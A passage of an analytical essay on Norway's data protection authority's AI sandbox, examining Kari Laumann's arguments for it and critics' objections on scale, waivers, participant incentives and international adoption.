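- a channel where the public can report suspected insurance fraud
- sharing data between banks to combat money laundering, for which the project found some, but limited, room in current law.

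The authority's short descriptions of these projects do not mention AI, so the wider scope has made a difference. Participants also wrote some of the final reports themselves. *Datadeling for å bekjempe bedrageri* (2026), on payment fraud, is by DNB, Nordea, SpareBank 1, Eika Gruppen and Norsk Regnesentral, and the insurance organisation Finans Norge Forsikringsdrift wrote the report on its reporting channel. This may save the authority time, but readers now get the participants' version of its guidance. The authority later used the insurance project when it commented on proposed changes to the Financial Institutions Act (Datatilsynet).

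Norway is also planning a separate sandbox under the AI Act. Digdir, through its centre KI Norge, will share the work with Datatilsynet and the communications authority, Nkom. The AI Act as originally adopted required each EU member state to have at least one sandbox by August 2026. Norway is not a member, so it has to bring the act into its own law.

The new sandbox will cover more than data protection. It will also give participants firmer protection than Datatilsynet's informal assurance, because the AI Act bars authorities from fining those who follow the agreed plan and act in good faith. The officials Paul and Åm interviewed doubted that regulators would learn as much from the EU's sandboxes if participants were exempt from the rules. They also expected more secrecy in those sandboxes than in Norway's, which would make it harder for other developers to learn from the results.

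## Her public case for sandboxes, and the objections to it

Laumann managed the sandbox from the start and later also headed a section at the authority, but public sources don't give a clear sequence of her posts. Tech Brew said in 2021 that she ran the project. In December 2022 she headed the section for research, analysis and policy and was also the sandbox's project manager, according to *How to play in the AI sandbox* (2022), the page for an online panel held by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. At the Internet Governance Forum in October 2023, the host still introduced her as the sandbox's project manager.

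Two other titles are harder to date. An undated OECD profile lists her as acting head of department for research, analysis and politics. The conference profile *Ms. Kari Laumann* lists her as head of technology and analysis, but the same text appears with the programmes for April 2022, April 2023 and June 2024, so it does not show when she took the post. Her latest known appearance is at that conference on 12 June 2024, in a session on compliance sandboxes. No statement by her from 2025 or 2026 has been found, and her post in those years is unclear.

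Her public case for the sandbox comes mainly from the 2021 interview with Tech Brew, the 2022 panel and the 2023 forum. LaCasse's *Are EU AI Act sandboxes viable without GDPR waivers for experimentation?* reports on the panel. The record of the forum is a set of live captions with obvious mistakes (the ICO appears as "the RCO"), so her exact words there are less certain. In all three she spoke about privacy, fairness and transparency, but not about other risks from AI.

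### Examples instead of more general rules

Laumann wanted the sandbox to produce worked examples because, as she told Tech Brew, there was "a lot of uncertainty on how to interpret the rules into practical solutions". At the 2022 panel she said the aim was to help companies understand the rules and "explore the gray areas". She linked this aim to the EU's wish for innovation that respects European values and fundamental rights.

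The argument is strong for a law like the GDPR, which mostly sets principles. Whether a company is using too much data depends on what its product is for. A general guideline cannot settle that for every product, but an example can be more precise. One sandbox participant, Simplifai, had an AI tool that sorts and archives public bodies' correspondence. According to Paul and Åm, the authority told the company that a legal basis for using AI to archive letters does not necessarily cover letting the algorithm keep learning from them. Developers of quite different tools can use that distinction.

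The examples have less legal weight than a "precedent", the term Tech Brew used for them. The exit reports are guidance, and a court or another country's data protection authority may read the GDPR differently.

Paul and Åm also worry about how the authority arrives at its examples. As it works out what a vague rule means, project by project, it makes choices about how the public sector should use AI. They think this could close off public debate about those choices. Outsiders can criticise the published reasoning, but only after the authority and the participant have worked it out together.

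The examples also cover some issues more than others. Paul and Åm found that discrimination came up in some projects, including NAV's, but was much less prominent than data minimisation, informed consent and unlawful monitoring. Companies had asked the authority what a fair algorithm looks like, but the sandbox has given them less guidance on that question.

### Whether helping one helps many

Rashida Richardson, an AI researcher and visiting scholar at Rutgers Law School, was generally critical of AI sandboxes in the same Tech Brew article and considered their lack of scalability a major challenge. Norway has a well-resourced regulator, but the first round of its sandbox had room for only four of 25 applicants. Richardson still thought "it's worth testing out ideas like this", since no single model of AI regulation would fit everywhere.

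Laumann's answer is that helping one company helps many, and this does not depend on admitting more of them. She told the forum that the sandbox takes a lot of resources because the authority examines each case in depth. On admissions, an official told Paul and Åm in an interview that a company whose questions matter only to itself needs ordinary guidance, not a sandbox.

Denise Wong, deputy commissioner of Singapore's data protection commission, told the forum that a sandbox is "not a tool for volume". Singapore handles perhaps six to ten cases a year, which take three to six months each on average, and offers quick advice through separate policy clinics. Norway also offers advice outside its sandbox. The authority's ordinary guidance service received 5,289 enquiries in 2025, according to Datatilsynet's *Årsrapport for 2025*, so most organisations that want advice don't need a place in the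 sandbox. The small number of projects is a serious objection only if the findings don't reach other organisations.

The evidence here is weaker, as Stenstadvold and colleagues found in 2023. They suggested testing the exit reports on their intended readers, writing versions at different technical levels and holding workshops with developers. They also proposed a register of topics that recur across projects, so that a developer could look up a problem without knowing which project had dealt with it.

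The authority now treats the sandbox as part of its ordinary guidance, and it has developed a way to admit projects continuously and publish findings faster and more simply (Datatilsynet). These changes should help with the delays that participants and staff had complained about, but they do less to show whether developers use the findings.

A project can also help others by influencing the law. Paul and Åm note that the authority draws on sandbox lessons when it comments on proposed legislation. Its director, Line Coll, wrote that the four projects with the financial regulator had produced concrete results for legislation and for the industry's own systems. Laumann did not make this argument in the three statements, but it supports her claim better than the newsletter and podcast figures do, because a change in the law reaches companies that never read an exit report.

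Richardson also argued that a sandbox needs a regulator with money and power, and she doubted that the United States had one outside finance. Laumann stressed funding too, telling Tech Brew that two and a half years of guaranteed government money had made a difference. But even the Norwegian authority is short of staff time. It received 1,848 complaints from individuals in 2025, about twice as many as the year before. Many complainants had written theirs with AI tools, which made the complaints longer and harder to assess. The authority wrote that minor complaints it has to handle were taking time from inspections and guidance.

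A small sandbox may also be unfair to those left out. At the forum, an audience member asked how regulators could avoid giving participants an unfair advantage over competitors, and avoid capture, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Laumann did not answer this question. Lorrayne Porciuncula, who heads the DataSphere Initiative, a non-profit that promotes data sandboxes, said open calls can bring in companies the regulator does not usually deal with. Agne Vaiciukeviciute, a Lithuanian deputy minister, said her country requires participants to involve universities and civil society.

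Laumann's practice of publishing the findings is a partial answer. A competitor can read the exit report for free but does not get months of discussion about its own product. In reply to the scale objection, she explains why a small sandbox could be worthwhile, but nobody has shown how much outsiders gain from it.

### The dispute over waivers

On the 2022 panel, Laumann acknowledged, "Our sandbox doesn't give very many perks, except for guidance."

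Alongside this, LaCasse reported two criticisms of the EU's draft AI Act. Alberto Di Felice of DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, wanted the act to waive companies' liability under the GDPR for how they handled personal data in sandbox experiments. He thought too few companies would take part otherwise. Patrick Grady, an AI policy analyst, called the act's sandbox provisions "a sandbag" that would burden firms with more complexity and give them little relief from existing rules.

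Neither focused on Norway, but the incentive problem applies there too. A company that gets no legal protection in return for showing its system to the authority may prefer to keep quiet or pay a law firm.

Laumann explained at the forum that the GDPR strictly limits a data protection authority to handling cases, enforcing the law and giving guidance. She called the sandbox "dialogue-based guidance", which puts it in the last category. This explains well why Datatilsynet does not hand out waivers, but it doesn't answer Di Felice, because he wanted legislators to change the law.

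The better argument against waivers is that other people would bear the risk. In Secure Practice's project, the data would come from its clients' employees, who might have little say in whether their employer took part. If Secure Practice misused their data, a waiver would protect the company, but the employees would still be harmed. Laumann did not make this argument explicitly, although her remark about fundamental rights suggests it.

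Paul and Åm support the Norwegian choice and call the combination of no exemptions and public findings "crucial and useful". But they point out that without exemptions, the authority has to choose projects at an early, rather hypothetical stage instead of testing finished systems on real people. The sandbox can therefore reveal a good deal about whether a planned system would be lawful, but less about its effects once people depend on it.

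Erlend Andreas Gjære of Secure Practice, who was on the same panel as Laumann, gave a company's reasons for joining anyway. He acknowledged that "you could get shut down," but said the authority had been approachable in recent years and he expected a good two-way discussion. He also thought that regulatory scrutiny would improve the product, and that a company has to obey the law whether or not it joins a sandbox.

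This shows that a waiver is not always necessary. The 63 applications submitted over the first four rounds, without any promise of a waiver, also support this. But Gjære speaks for a company that applied, and companies that stayed away out of fear are not on record. The number of applications also fell from round to round, although the authority had other explanations for that.

His reasons also depend on trusting this regulator. Officials told Paul and Åm that colleagues abroad often ask why any business would join on Norway's terms. The officials did not seem very worried, because most projects were at an early stage and nothing "horrific" had come up. At an earlier workshop, an official suggested that Norwegians' trust in the public sector makes open discussion easier. A company facing a more distant or punitive authority could reasonably decide differently.

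Other speakers at the forum disagreed about what attracts companies. A lawyer who had worked with Pakistan's central bank said that start-ups in its innovation scheme cared more about getting approval than about the money on offer. Norway's sandbox provides neither. Ololade Shyllon, head of privacy policy for Africa, the Middle East and Turkey at Meta, said there must be an obvious benefit to participants, such as access to regulators, test facilities or certificates. Norway offers only access to regulators, but that may be enough for a small company with a difficult legal question. Stenstadvold and colleagues found that taking part also gave organisations a reason to go through with projects they considered risky because the law was unclear.

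The final AI Act partly met Di Felice's wishes by offering protection from fines. Paul and Åm cite the researcher Genicot's warning that this could amount to an exemption in practice if companies test high-risk systems on real people without strict enforcement. Norway's planned sandbox under the act could test the incentive argument better than Gjære's testimony does. If companies that avoided Datatilsynet's sandbox apply to the new one, the lack of legal protection probably deterred them.

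### Sharing the model abroad

At the forum, Laumann was also asked how well a sandbox transfers between countries. She said the authority had learned a great deal from the ICO but had adapted the model because of cultural and other differences. Many countries in Europe and beyond had since contacted Norway, and the authority tried to share its experience as generously as the ICO had. She said there is no single definition of a sandbox, so she advised regulators to find out what their target group needs and "make it your own".

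Others wanted more uniformity. Yordanka Ivanova, a legal and policy officer at the European Commission, had said on the 2022 panel that she hoped established authorities would develop good practice that could lead to a common standard. Shyllon said Meta favoured harmonised policy, but Vaiciukeviciute thought it was too early to harmonise and preferred cooperation across borders.

Laumann's advice makes sense for the design of a sandbox, such as who may apply and how many workshops to hold, but less so for the legal answers a sandbox gives. The same GDPR applies across the European Economic Area, and a company that sells in several countries gains little if each authority's sandbox interprets it differently.

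Some countries may not be able to adapt the model at all. Shyllon said that many regulators in Africa and the Middle East were still building up their organisations while the public waited impatiently for them to enforce the law, and could not easily spare people for a slow scheme with uncertain benefits. Porciuncula was more optimistic and said that regulators wrongly believe they must be very sophisticated to run a sandbox. That may be true of simpler schemes, but Laumann describes hers as having guaranteed funding and working deeply on each case, which fits Shyllon's account better.
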